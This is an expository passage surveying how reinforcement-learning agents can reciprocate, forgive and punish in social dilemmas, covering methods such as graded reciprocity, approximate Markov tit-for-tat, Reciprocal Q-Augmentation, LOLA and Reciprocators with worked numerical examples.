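When cooperation comes in degrees, the agent can forgive by returning slightly more than it received. Van Lange and colleagues tested this with their coin game, in which participants played with a program they believed was a person. The program returned either what it had received in the previous round or one coin more. In some conditions, the computer removed two coins from a gift in every sixth round without telling the recipient.

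| Average coins given by participants | No errors | With errors |
|---|---|---|
| Partner returns the same number | 7.6 | 4.6 to 5.5 |
| Partner returns one more | 6.8 | 6.3 to 6.8 |

Errors sharply reduced giving when the partner copied exactly, but had no significant effect when the partner added a coin. Without errors, giving didn't differ significantly between the two partners. Adding the coin risked little, because a participant who gave nothing would have received only one coin a round.

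Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2016), in *The Game of Reciprocation Habits*, describe graded reciprocity with two formulas. Let x_i(t) be what agent i gives in round t, k_i its kindness (what it gives at the start), and r_i, between 0 and 1, the weight it puts on the partner's last action. An agent with a "fixed" attitude mixes the partner's last action with its own kindness:

x_i(t) = (1 − r_i)k_i + r_i·x_j(t − 1).

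An agent with a "floating" attitude mixes it with its own last action:

x_i(t) = (1 − r_i)x_i(t − 1) + r_i·x_j(t − 1).

When an agent with kindness 0 and r = 0.2 interacts with one with kindness 0.5 and r = 0.7, they converge on the same level of giving, 0.11, if both are floating. If both are fixed, the less kind agent settles at 0.03 and the kinder one at 0.17. Tit-for-tat is the extreme case with r = 1, in which a single error makes the two agents alternate indefinitely.

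Floating and fixed agents also respond differently to errors. Suppose two floating agents with r = 0.5 are both giving 8 coins, and an accident cuts one gift to 6. They settle at 7, so repeated accidents like this would erode cooperation. Fixed agents return to their old level because each gift depends partly on their constant kindness, k. But a fixed agent also keeps giving (1 − r)k to a partner that never gives anything.

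Polevoy and colleagues also worked out how responsive an agent needs to be. Let β be the partner's loss from giving one unit divided by its gain from receiving one. A selfish partner that is less kind than the agent does best to copy it fully if the agent's responsiveness, r, is above β, and to ignore it if r is below β. In the coin game, β is 0.5. A fixed agent with kindness 0.5 and r = 0.7 would lead such a partner to give 0.5. If r were 0.3, a partner with no kindness of its own would do best to give nothing and receive 0.35 in every round. These results assume that both sides choose their habits once and care only about the long run.

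Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, add limits on memory and on the size of the response. The agent compares the partner's current level of cooperation with the partner's own average over the last k rounds:

signal = current cooperation − average over the last k rounds

response = ρ·tanh(κ·signal), with ρ = ρ₀·D^η.

The tanh function is nearly a straight line for small signals and levels off at 1 and −1, so the agent responds roughly in proportion to small changes, and its response to large ones is capped. The constant κ sets how quickly the response levels off. D, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent depends on the partner, and ρ₀ and η set how strongly that dependence affects the response. The model then multiplies the response by the agent's trust in the partner, which falls three times as fast as it grows.

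A serious weakness of this baseline is that it adjusts to bad treatment. Let k = 5 and κ = 2, and suppose a partner that has been cooperating at 0.8 drops to 0.2 and stays there. The tanh term is −0.83 in the first round, then −0.74, −0.62, −0.45 and −0.24, and after that zero, so the agent now treats 0.2 as normal. If the partner then returns to 0.8, the agent counts it as unusual kindness. A fixed standard, such as an agreed level of service, would avoid this, and Pant and Yu's method allows for one.

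Tying the response to dependence also favours the stronger side. With η = 1.5, an agent whose dependence on its partner is D = 0.1 responds about a twentieth as strongly as one with D = 0.8. A powerful machine would then hardly react to good or bad treatment from a person.

Pant and Yu derive that the agent forgives an isolated defection after between k and 2k rounds, but in their simulations of 15,625 parameter settings, cooperation recovered within 2k rounds in only 88% of cases, perhaps because trust recovers more slowly than memory fades. The simulations checked that the model behaved as intended but didn't test whether a selfish partner could exploit it. The mathematics also has a gap. The model adds the response to the agent's utility, but the response doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so it can't change which action is best in that round. A designer would have to apply the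 response directly to the agent's next move.

### What counts as a defection

All these rules assume that the agent can tell how cooperative an action is. In a laboratory game, the experimenter decides this in advance. In Cleanup, the game with the river and the orchard, an agent turns, walks, cleans and picks apples, and no single step counts as cooperating. Walking away from the river could be defection or the end of a fair turn at cleaning. The apples may also grow long after the cleaning that produced them. A partner can also do harm by accident, or give little because it has little.

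The simplest approach is to judge actions, for example by treating every driver who moves out of turn as a defector. This is fast and easy to explain, but someone has to list the actions in advance, and the same action can mean different things. A driver who moves out of turn may be letting an ambulance pass. Designers can also train a program to recognise defection from examples, though someone still has to choose the examples.

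An agent can judge its partner by results, measuring how much better or worse off the partner has left it, without needing a list of good and bad actions. However, it will blame the partner for bad luck and may miss harm that shows up later. It will also underrate a partner with few resources, because a gift of four coins counts the same from a player who has only four as from a player who has ten. Measuring gifts as a share of what each player could give is fairer, but it gives partners a reason to understate what they have.

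Judging intentions works well when they are visible. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2013), in *It's the thought that counts*, repeated two of the games with a one-in-eight error rate but showed each player what the other had meant to do. Cooperation rose to the level seen in games without errors. More than two-thirds of participants used rules that ignored outcomes. Where cooperation brought only small gains, about 15% also punished accidental defections. Where the gains were large, about 19% retaliated only if the partner had meant to defect and had done so.

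Agents usually can't see each other's intentions, and asking about them only partly makes up for this. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which players could state their intended move. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least once. The messages increased cooperation when cooperating brought large gains and reduced it when the gains were small.

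The alternative is to infer intentions from behaviour. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that values its own payoff plus B times its partner's payoff, where B is its estimate of the probability that the partner follows the same principle. B starts at 0.5, and the remaining probability is divided among the other types of player the agent knows about, such as selfish and altruistic ones. After each action, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, according to how likely each type was to act that way.

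Suppose helping costs 1 point and gives the other side 3. The agent helps if 3B is greater than 1, where B is the weight it gives the other side's gain. B starts at 0.5 for a stranger, so the agent helps. With a 5% error rate, if the partner refuses at the first meeting, B drops to 0.09 and the agent stops helping. If the partner helps once and then refuses, B rises to 0.66 and falls back to 0.5, so the agent keeps helping. It forgives more as evidence of good intentions builds up, without a separate setting for forgiveness. It also considers how much the favour costs. If helping costs 2 points, the agent itself would refuse a stranger, so it doesn't hold a stranger's refusal against them.

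Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations where costs, benefits and the number of options changed in every interaction and actions had no labels. When each pair met nine times, it outcompeted selfish players at error rates below 30%. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, fixed cooperative rules such as generous tit-for-tat broke down at error rates above 10%, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still did best at 20% to 30%.

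The method needs a good list of the types of partner the agent might meet. These simulations supplied one, but people may fit none of the types. The formula also makes the agent value only partners that share its own principle, which is unattractive. Once the agent is sure a partner is an unconditional altruist, B falls to zero, and the agent has no reason to return that partner's help.

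## Training an agent to switch between cooperation and punishment

In a game like Cleanup, where no single step counts as cooperating, an agent has to learn how to cooperate before it can decide whether to. In one family of methods, the designer handles these problems separately by training one policy that cooperates and another that doesn't, then adding a rule for switching between them.

### When cooperation is a course of action

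Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, defined the kind of game these methods are for. Take a game in which two players move through changing situations and collect rewards along the way. Choose one set of policies to count as cooperative and another, with no overlap, to count as defecting. Let a policy from each set play whole games against itself and against the other, and add up the discounted rewards. The results are four totals that correspond to R, S, T and P in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting situation,

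R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies both parts of the last condition. Chicken satisfies only T > R, but it still qualifies.

The designer has to decide which policies count as cooperative. In a game called Gathering, two agents collect apples, and either can temporarily remove the other by hitting it twice with a beam. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired. Agents trained where apples were plentiful fired less, and their policies counted as cooperative. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn a reward together if both are near the prey when one catches it. Both games produced the four payoff totals of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but those totals don't include how hard each policy is to learn, and the same change could make cooperation more likely in one game and less likely in the other.

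An agent also needs some memory to reciprocate, because the current state of a game may not show how its partner behaved earlier. But memory alone isn't enough. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained pairs of selfish learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Even though the learners could remember the previous round and each game began as if both had just cooperated, they learned to cooperate reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move even in a single round.

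### Keeping an account of the partner's gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built the switching rule by hand. Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works as follows:

1. Train a pair of agents in self-play, giving each the sum of both rewards. This produces the cooperative policy.
2. Train another pair, giving each only its own reward. This produces the selfish policy.
3. In a real game, start with the cooperative policy. At each step, compare the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If they differ, simulate many games from each action, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is its estimated gain from deviating.
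4. Add that gain to a running account.
5. When the account passes a threshold, use more simulations to find how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than α times the account. Play selfishly for that many steps, clear the account, and cooperate again.

With the junction payoffs (37, 30, 17 and 0), a partner that defects once against a cooperating agent gains 37 − 30 = 7 points. In each round of mutual defection, it loses 30 − 17 = 13 points compared with mutual cooperation. If α is 2, the partner has to lose more than 2 × 7 = 14 points, so one round of punishment is too short and the agent defects for two. With a continuation probability of 0.8, the partner's expected loss over those two rounds is 13 × 0.8 + 13 × 0.64 = 18.7 points, which is still above 14.

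A partner that always defects against this agent earns 37, 17 and 17 in a repeating cycle, an average of 23.7, so it would do better to cooperate. The agent averages only 11.3, less than the 17 it would earn by always defecting, because it returns to cooperation after every punishment and loses out again. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to limit this loss. Unlike tit-for-tat, the agent resumes cooperating whether or not the partner cooperated during the punishment, so two such agents don't keep taking turns to retaliate after a single defection.

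The method comes with a guarantee. Let g be the most that the partner could gain from a single deviation in any state, and let d be the discount factor. The partner does best by cooperating if, in every state,

value of mutual cooperation − value of mutual defection > g/d.

At the junction, this becomes 13/(1 − d) > 7/d, or d > 0.35, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation. Shorter punishments work only if the partner is more patient. One round deters defection only if d is at least 0.54, and two rounds only if it is at least 0.39. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's estimates are exact and that the partner cannot do better during the punishment than by playing selfishly too.

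Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in a game called Coins, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The table shows average points per game.

| Agent's policy | Agent with a copy of itself | Agent with a selfish partner | Cooperative partner earns | Selfish partner earns |
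|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Running account | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Permanent retaliation | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

With the running account, a partner earned about twice as much by cooperating as by being selfish. An agent that retaliated permanently did no better than a purely selfish one, because it defected for good as soon as its partner's action differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. Two cooperative players can take different routes to the same coin, so the agent mistook cooperation for defection almost immediately. On average, the running account records no gain from such harmless differences.

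Training against the same agent in Coins also taught a selfish learner to cooperate, whereas learners that trained against an always cooperative or always selfish agent learned to take every coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich could not repeat this result in a version of the video game Pong, where training became unstable once the learner had to give future rewards enough weight for the punishment to matter.

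### Watching only one's own rewards

The running account depends on the agent seeing the partner's actions, knowing the partner's rewards and having time to run simulations. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), the same two researchers dropped all three requirements. Their second agent tracks only its own average reward. It cooperates while that average is above

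threshold = (1 − α) × average when both cooperate + α × average when only the agent cooperates.

At the junction, α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. If the agent's average falls to 27 or below, it switches to the selfish policy. The partner can get the agent to cooperate again by cooperating while it defects, which raises the agent's average. In practice, the researchers set the threshold from simulated games to allow for bad luck.

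They showed that in the long run this agent cooperates with cooperators, and that a partner that keeps the agent's average below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. This result holds only if long-run averages don't depend on how the game started. A partner can still gain by defecting in slightly fewer than one round in ten, which keeps the agent's average above 27 and earns the partner about 30.7 points a round, compared with 30 for always cooperating.

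Punishment can also come very late. After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent stops cooperating at the partner's third defection in a row. After 200 rounds, it takes 23 defections, because the long record of cooperation keeps the average high.

The method did well in Fishery, a game in which two agents on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. Young fish are worth one point and mature fish three. The fish mature as they swim across, so cooperating means letting the young ones pass. Agents using the method kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly limited their losses against selfish partners.

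The weakness appeared in tests on two versions of Pong. In the ordinary version, a player who scored gained one point and the other player lost two. In the risky version, the other player lost 20 points with a probability of 10%, so the expected loss was the same but the other player usually lost nothing. The table compares the two methods over games of fixed length.

| | Ordinary: own rewards | Ordinary: running account | Risky: own rewards | Risky: running account |
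|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's loss to a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly itself | 4.6 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| Partner's benefit from cooperating instead of being selfish | 3.3 | 2.6 | −5.7 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary version, the simpler method did about as well as the one that needed more computation. In the risky version, the agent that tracked only its own rewards often detected selfish play too late, and its partner did better by being selfish. Peysakhovich and Lerer concluded that a good agent would have to combine both kinds of evidence.

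### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that falls between these two. Its agent observes the state of the game and the partner's actions but receives only its own reward. It estimates the partner's interests by modelling itself in the partner's place.

The agent first learns a model of how the partner responds to it. One neural network keeps a running summary of the game from the state and both players' actions. A second network turns the summary into a short numerical description of the partner's current behaviour. A third uses this description, the state and an action the agent is considering to predict how likely the partner is to take each of its actions. Training penalises wrong predictions and sudden jumps in the description. But when both players move at once,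 the partner can't see the agent's current action, so the model learns which moves tend to occur together, not whether one causes the other.

The agent also learns an ordinary value function, Q(s, a, b), which estimates its own future reward when it takes action a and the partner takes action b in state s. Let b′ be the partner's predicted response to a. The method adds a second term to produce a cooperative value function and subtracts it to produce a defecting one:

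Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α_C·Q(s, b′, a)

Q_D(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − α_D·Q(s, b′, a).

The second term swaps the two actions to estimate what the agent would earn if it made the partner's move and the partner made the agent's. The agent trains one policy on each function. The table shows this calculation for a single round at the junction, with both weights set to 1, future rewards left out, and the partner making the predicted move.

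| Agent's action | Partner's predicted action | Cooperative value | Defecting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 30 + 30 = 60 | 30 − 30 = 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 37 + 0 = 37 | 37 − 0 = 37 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 + 37 = 37 | 0 − 37 = −37 |
| Defect | Defect | 17 + 17 = 34 | 17 − 17 = 0 |

The cooperative policy cooperates even with a partner it expects to defect, since 37 is more than 34. It therefore behaves like an agent that maximises the sum of the two payoffs, and a selfish partner can exploit it. With a weight of α_C = 0.5 instead, the policy would cooperate with an expected cooperator (45 against 37) and defect against an expected defector (25.5 against 18.5).

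To limit exploitation, the agent keeps a cumulative total, G:

δ = value expected if the partner acted as the agent's own cooperative policy would − value given the partner's actual action

G = max(0, previous G + δ).

Both values come from the cooperative function. When G exceeds a set limit, the agent follows its defecting policy for K steps, then resets G to zero and cooperates again. G can't fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit for later defections. Lerer and Peysakhovich's account doesn't include this minimum.

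The swapped term is the same in both halves of δ and cancels out, so δ measures the harm to the agent, while the running account measures the partner's gain. At the junction, a defection adds about 30 to G, but the running account shows a gain of 7. Also, because K is fixed, the punishment may not outweigh the gain. Two rounds of punishment that take 26 points from a partner will deter a defection worth 7 points, but not one worth 30.

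### Whether one such agent can teach ordinary learners

Morri and colleagues used four games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. In the repeated Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting together, but a player who hunts alone loses a point. In the repeated Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. The fourth game, CleanUp-Lite, is a small version of Cleanup in which an agent can also "zap" its partner out of play for five rounds.

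The researchers first had agents with only the cooperative policy play copies of themselves, and compared them with six standard algorithms. One of these, QMIX, learns from the sum of both players' rewards. Over five training runs per game, the cooperative agents reached the best possible total in all three simpler games, and none of the standard algorithms did so consistently. The cooperative agents still reached it when the two players had different payoffs. In CleanUp-Lite, they had the highest total reward and divided it almost equally, while QMIX divided its total very unevenly.

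Those results show that the agents can cooperate, but not that they reciprocate. Against a selfish learner using PPO, a widely used algorithm, the purely cooperative agent earned 0.7 points a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the learner earned 3.7. The researchers then let the agent switch between cooperation and punishment, testing one version with both policies trained in advance and another that learned them while playing. The table shows the two players' combined reward per round.

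| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with pre-trained switching agent | PPO with switching agent still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the first two games, only near-constant mutual cooperation can produce totals this high, so a single agent taught an ordinary learner to cooperate. The result for the Traveler's Dilemma is weaker when both sides are learning, because the difference between 14 and 16.8 is small compared with the variation between runs. PPO was a reasonable learner to test because it had cooperated least when playing itself, but it was the only ordinary learner tested.

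Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite. Two PPO learners earned a combined reward of 14, a PPO learner and the purely cooperative agent earned 18, and a PPO learner and the switching agent earned 16. Rewards varied widely in all three pairings. The PPO learner cleaned more when its partner could punish it, but the pair still earned less than when the agent always cooperated. In this game, players gain most by dividing the work well, and punishing a partner by zapping it also stops it from cleaning.

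### Partners with other roles or other ideas of fairness

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation assumes that both players have the same actions and that the outcomes rank in the same order for both. A self-driving car and a commuter driving another car roughly fit these assumptions, but a self-driving car and a pedestrian don't, because the pedestrian can't make the car's moves and stands to lose far more in a collision. An agent that judged the pedestrian's interests by its own value function would badly underestimate the harm to the pedestrian.

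Even players with matching actions can disagree about what cooperation requires. Stastny and colleagues studied this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), using a version of Coins in which the best coins need both players and benefit one of them more. Always taking these shared coins maximises the total payoff, but letting the disadvantaged player take some coins alone is fairer. They trained agents separately with Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, some to maximise the total and some to limit inequality as well. On their scale, 0 means cooperation broke down and 1 is the best outcome by either standard.

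Two agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. When the second player also cared about equality, the score fell to 0.12, because the agents mistook moves meant to be fair for defection and punished them. When only the first player also cared about equality, the score was 0.92, so the drop depended on which player cared about equality.

Stastny and colleagues then let agents accept either standard and check for an honest disagreement before punishing. When the second player had this flexibility, the result rose from 0.12 to 0.69. But a flexible agent ends up following whatever standard a stubborn partner insists on.

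Separate training adds another difficulty because selfish training lacks the relative stability of cooperative training, which amounts to one learner controlling both players. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a learner can treat the other player as part of its environment only while that player's policy stays fixed. Morri and colleagues avoid training both sides in advance, but their formula for updating the agent's policy averages over the partner's actual policy. An outside partner would not reveal that policy, so a designer would have to estimate it.

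### More than two players

In a two-player game, an agent can easily identify whom to blame and punish. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) presents a four-player game in which this is not straightforward. Each agent stays in its own room and can collect coins there. An agent that collects another agent's coin loses one point, and the coin's owner gains two. In one version, the agents can help each other in pairs. In the other, A can help only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A, so no agent can return a favour directly.

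Agents that combined trained policies with pairwise tit-for-tat earned 64 points per 100 steps as a group in the first version and only 6 in the second. Le Gléau and colleagues replaced pairwise tit-for-tat with a rule that detects cycles of help and adjusts how much the agent gives according to how well the whole cycle is working. With this rule, the group earned 67 points in the first version and 65 in the second.

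In a further test of the circular game, the researchers told the agents who was cooperating with whom. A player facing these agents earned about 15 points more per 100 steps by cooperating than by defecting. When the agents had to work out for themselves who was cooperating, a player earned 16 points more by defecting. The agents were then almost as easy to exploit as unconditional cooperators, even though they could see the whole game and every action. The number of policies to train roughly doubles with each extra player, because the agent needs one for every combination of players it might help.

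### False alarms and empty threats

Simulation can mislead an agent even when it has only one partner to watch. Stastny and colleagues found that long simulated games made their estimates of the partner's gain so variable that agents punished partners who had done nothing wrong. Comparing immediate rewards instead reduced these false alarms, but it can miss harm that shows up later. Replacing the simulations with a learned value function takes less computation, but the function needs examples of uncooperative play. A cooperative policy in Coins never takes the partner's coins, so its games contain none of the actions the function must judge. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add selfish and random play to the training data before their value function worked.

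Punishment can also fail because the uncooperative policy doesn't harm the partner. Suppose the self-driving car's best selfish option is to take another road. The commuter then has the junction to themselves, so they would welcome the car carrying out its threat to stop cooperating. Selfish training finds what is best for the agent, which need not be bad for the partner. Stastny and colleagues therefore trained their punishing policy to minimise the partner's reward, and the minus sign in Reciprocal Q-Augmentation has a similar effect.

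That solution can lead to too much punishment. In CleanUp-Lite, the switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training against PPO, compared with 31,000 by the purely cooperative agent. Removing the zap from the defecting policy's actions would limit the agent to withholding favours, but the designer would then have to check that the partner still loses more without those favours than it gains by defecting.

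## Rewarding reciprocity and influencing how a partner learns

The switching methods do not change an agent's reward; they add a hand-written rule for choosing between two policies. A designer can instead put reciprocity into the training signal, so that the agent learns a single policy that both cooperates and retaliates. One way is to give the agent extra reward for treating its partner as the partner treated it. Another is to train the agent on the assumption that its partner is also learning, and that the agent's current behaviour therefore affects what the partner does later.

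### Early methods: matching a partner and uncertain loyalties

Two studies from 2019 and 2020 are now mostly of historical interest, but newer methods reuse their ideas. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two kinds of agent together. "Innovators" learned only from the rewards of the game. "Imitators" also received

extra reward = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

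where N measures how helpful each agent has been recently. The extra reward is never positive and reaches its maximum, zero, when both have been equally helpful. An imitator loses by being less helpful than its partner, but also by being more helpful.

The researchers measured helpfulness in two ways. In the first, they wrote a formula for each game. In Coins, an agent lost a point of helpfulness for each coin it took of the other player's colour, and in Cleanup it gained one for each piece of waste it removed. Older actions counted for less. In the second, the imitator learned the measure itself:

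helpfulness of an action = imitator's expected future reward after the innovator's action − its expected future reward before it.

The imitator then applied the same estimates to its own actions, as if it were the innovator. This works only if both players have the same actions, payoffs and view of the game, so in Coins the researchers had to swap the colours the innovator saw. The estimates were also unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely took, so the researchers penalised imitators for taking them.

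In Coins, both versions earned more in total than selfish learners, but neither came close to the nearly perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich achieved with a running account. Eccles and colleagues thought that switching between two distinct policies gave the partner a clearer response to learn from.

They also tested one innovator with four imitators in Cleanup and in Harvest, where apples grow back faster if other apples are nearby and a patch picked bare never regrows. As selfish learners got better at picking, they stripped the orchard earlier. The average time at which they picked an apple was only 10% of the way through the game, compared with 50% for agents picking at a steady rate. Groups with imitators went through the same decline and then recovered. In Cleanup, the innovator regularly cleaned the river and the imitators joined in. When the researchers continued training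 copies of that innovator without imitators, the copies soon cleaned much less, so the imitators' responses had made cleaning worthwhile.

The evidence that imitators responded to the innovator is much stronger for the hand-written measure than for the learned one. The researchers trained a network to predict every agent's actions and used it to estimate how much one agent influenced another. With the hand-written measure, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for other pairs. With the learned measure, it was 0.35, not far above the 0.27 between selfish agents.

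*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), an OpenAI study, produced reciprocity without rewarding it directly. In each training game, every agent received a random mix of its own and other agents' rewards, but saw only a noisy description of the mix. An agent that couldn't tell whether its partner was a teammate had to judge by the partner's behaviour.

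The payoffs in Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, which were 4, 2, 0 and −2, show why the noise matters. Suppose an agent's training reward gives weight w to its partner's payoff and 1 − w to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 4(1 − w) − 2w = 4 − 6w. Against a defector, cooperating earns 6w − 2 and defecting earns 0. In both cases, cooperating is better in a single round if w is above 1/3, so an agent that knows w can ignore what its partner does. When Baker used teams that shared rewards equally and told agents exactly who was on their team, reciprocity never developed.

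Baker then tested the trained agents in the ordinary game, with no sharing or noise. They cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Agents trained to be purely selfish always defected. Training against earlier versions of the agents was also crucial. In groups of three, when agents first met a partner they had only watched play someone else, they usually responded to how that partner had played, although their use of reputation was far from perfect.

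The method needed a lot of experience in complicated games. In Oasis, a survival game with three agents and enough food for two, 1,000 training iterations took about 3.8 million games, and agents needed many iterations to form teams. When they did, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game because the other two had allied to keep it away from the food.

### Differentiating through a partner's learning step

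Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on what a partner learns to do. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the method that started this line of research.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the agent's and the partner's policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if the partner's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to increase

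V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η·∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step and η sets its size. For a small step, the expression is approximately V₁ + Δθ₂·∂V₁/∂θ₂. Differentiating it with respect to θ₁, while treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as fixed, gives the learning rule:

change in θ₁ = δ·∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη·(∂V₁/∂θ₂)·(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where δ sets the size of the agent's own step. Real policies have many parameters, so the derivatives are vectors and matrices. The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy by how much the agent can influence that change.

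In the junction example, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, suppose the car copies the commuter's last move with probability s and otherwise chooses at random, while the commuter waits with probability y. Each can adjust only its own probability. When y is 0.5, the commuter's average payoff changes with y at a rate of 25s − 12, so the commuter learns to wait more often only if s is above 0.48.

Changing s has no immediate effect on the car's payoff when y is 0.5, so an ordinary learner does not change it. But the car's payoff rises with y at a rate of 25 − 12s, and each unit of s adds 25 to the rate at which the commuter gains from waiting. LOLA's second term is therefore δη × 25 × (25 − 12s), which is always positive, so the car learns to copy the commuter more.

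Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation earned −1 a round and mutual defection −2. When they calculated the derivatives exactly, pairs of LOLA agents played consistently with tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06. Ordinary learners did so 21% of the time and averaged −1.98. When the researchers estimated the derivatives from sampled games, the LOLA figures were 66% and −1.17. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on surprising results, the researchers had not expected the agents to rediscover tit-for-tat.

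LOLA requires unusually detailed knowledge of the partner: its policy parameters, rewards, learning rule and step size. A designer can supply this when the partner is another copy of the agent, but not when it is a person such as a commuter. Foerster and colleagues therefore also tested agents that estimated their partner's parameters from its behaviour. In Coins, about 60% of the coins these agents picked up were their own colour, compared with 80% for agents given the parameters and 50% for players that ignore colour. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) applies a related idea to reputation.

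LOLA agents also do better than the learners they influence. When paired with an ordinary learner, the agent averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54, both better than two ordinary learners paired with each other. Later methods can exploit learners much more severely. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS (2022), doesn't need the partner's parameters or learning rule. It treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game and tries to maximise its own total reward. Training it requires resetting the partner to its untrained state many times.

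### Reciprocators: keeping a balance of influence

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces the "Reciprocator", an agent that influences its partner's learning without modelling that learning. Like an imitator, it earns an extra reward, but it keeps a running balance of how much each side has helped or harmed the other.

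The agent first estimates the influence of each action. The partner's influence on the agent is

I_partner = agent's expected return given both players' actions − its expected return averaged over what the partner usually does.

The second part is a baseline. It keeps the agent's own action fixed and asks how well the agent would have done on average, given the partner's habits. The agent estimates its own influence on the partner, I_agent, in the same way, using the partner's expected return. It then updates a balance B:

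B(t) = B(t − 1) + I_partner(t) − I_agent(t).

A positive balance means that the partner has helped more than the agent has. Finally, the agent receives

extra reward(t) = B(t − 1) × I_agent(t).

If the balance is positive, the agent earns extra reward for helping the partner. If it is negative, the agent earns extra reward for harming the partner, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

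Suppose that at the junction each player usually cooperates half the time, and that estimates of influence exclude future rounds. The balance starts at zero. In the first round, the agent cooperates and the partner defects.

- The agent gets 0 instead of an average of 15, so the partner's influence is −15.
- The partner gets 37 instead of an average of 27, so the agent's influence is +10.
- The balance becomes −15 − 10 = −25.

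In the second round, the partner cooperates. If the agent defects, the partner gets 0 instead of an average of 15, and the agent's extra reward is −25 × −15 = 375. If the agent cooperates, its extra reward is −375. After the agent defects, the balance is −25 + 10 + 15 = 0, so the agent has no further reason to retaliate. If the partner had defected again, mutual defection would have left the balance at −25, and the agent would still have had a reason to retaliate.

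Zhou and colleagues added this extra reward to the ordinary one and trained the agent with PPO. They updated the baselines only every few games, using records of many earlier games. This prevents a partner from quickly making defection look normal by defecting often, as it could with Pant and Yu's moving average.

Researchers compared several methods in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, calculating each player's expected reward exactly. Each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection.

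| Agent | Agent's reward with an ordinary learner | Ordinary learner's reward | Agent's reward with a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 | −1.01 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

All three shaping methods cooperated with copies of themselves. Against an ordinary learner, however, M-FOS took almost all the gains, while the Reciprocator shared them nearly equally and earned more than LOLA. When M-FOS played the Reciprocator, it scored only slightly better, −0.98 against −1.06.

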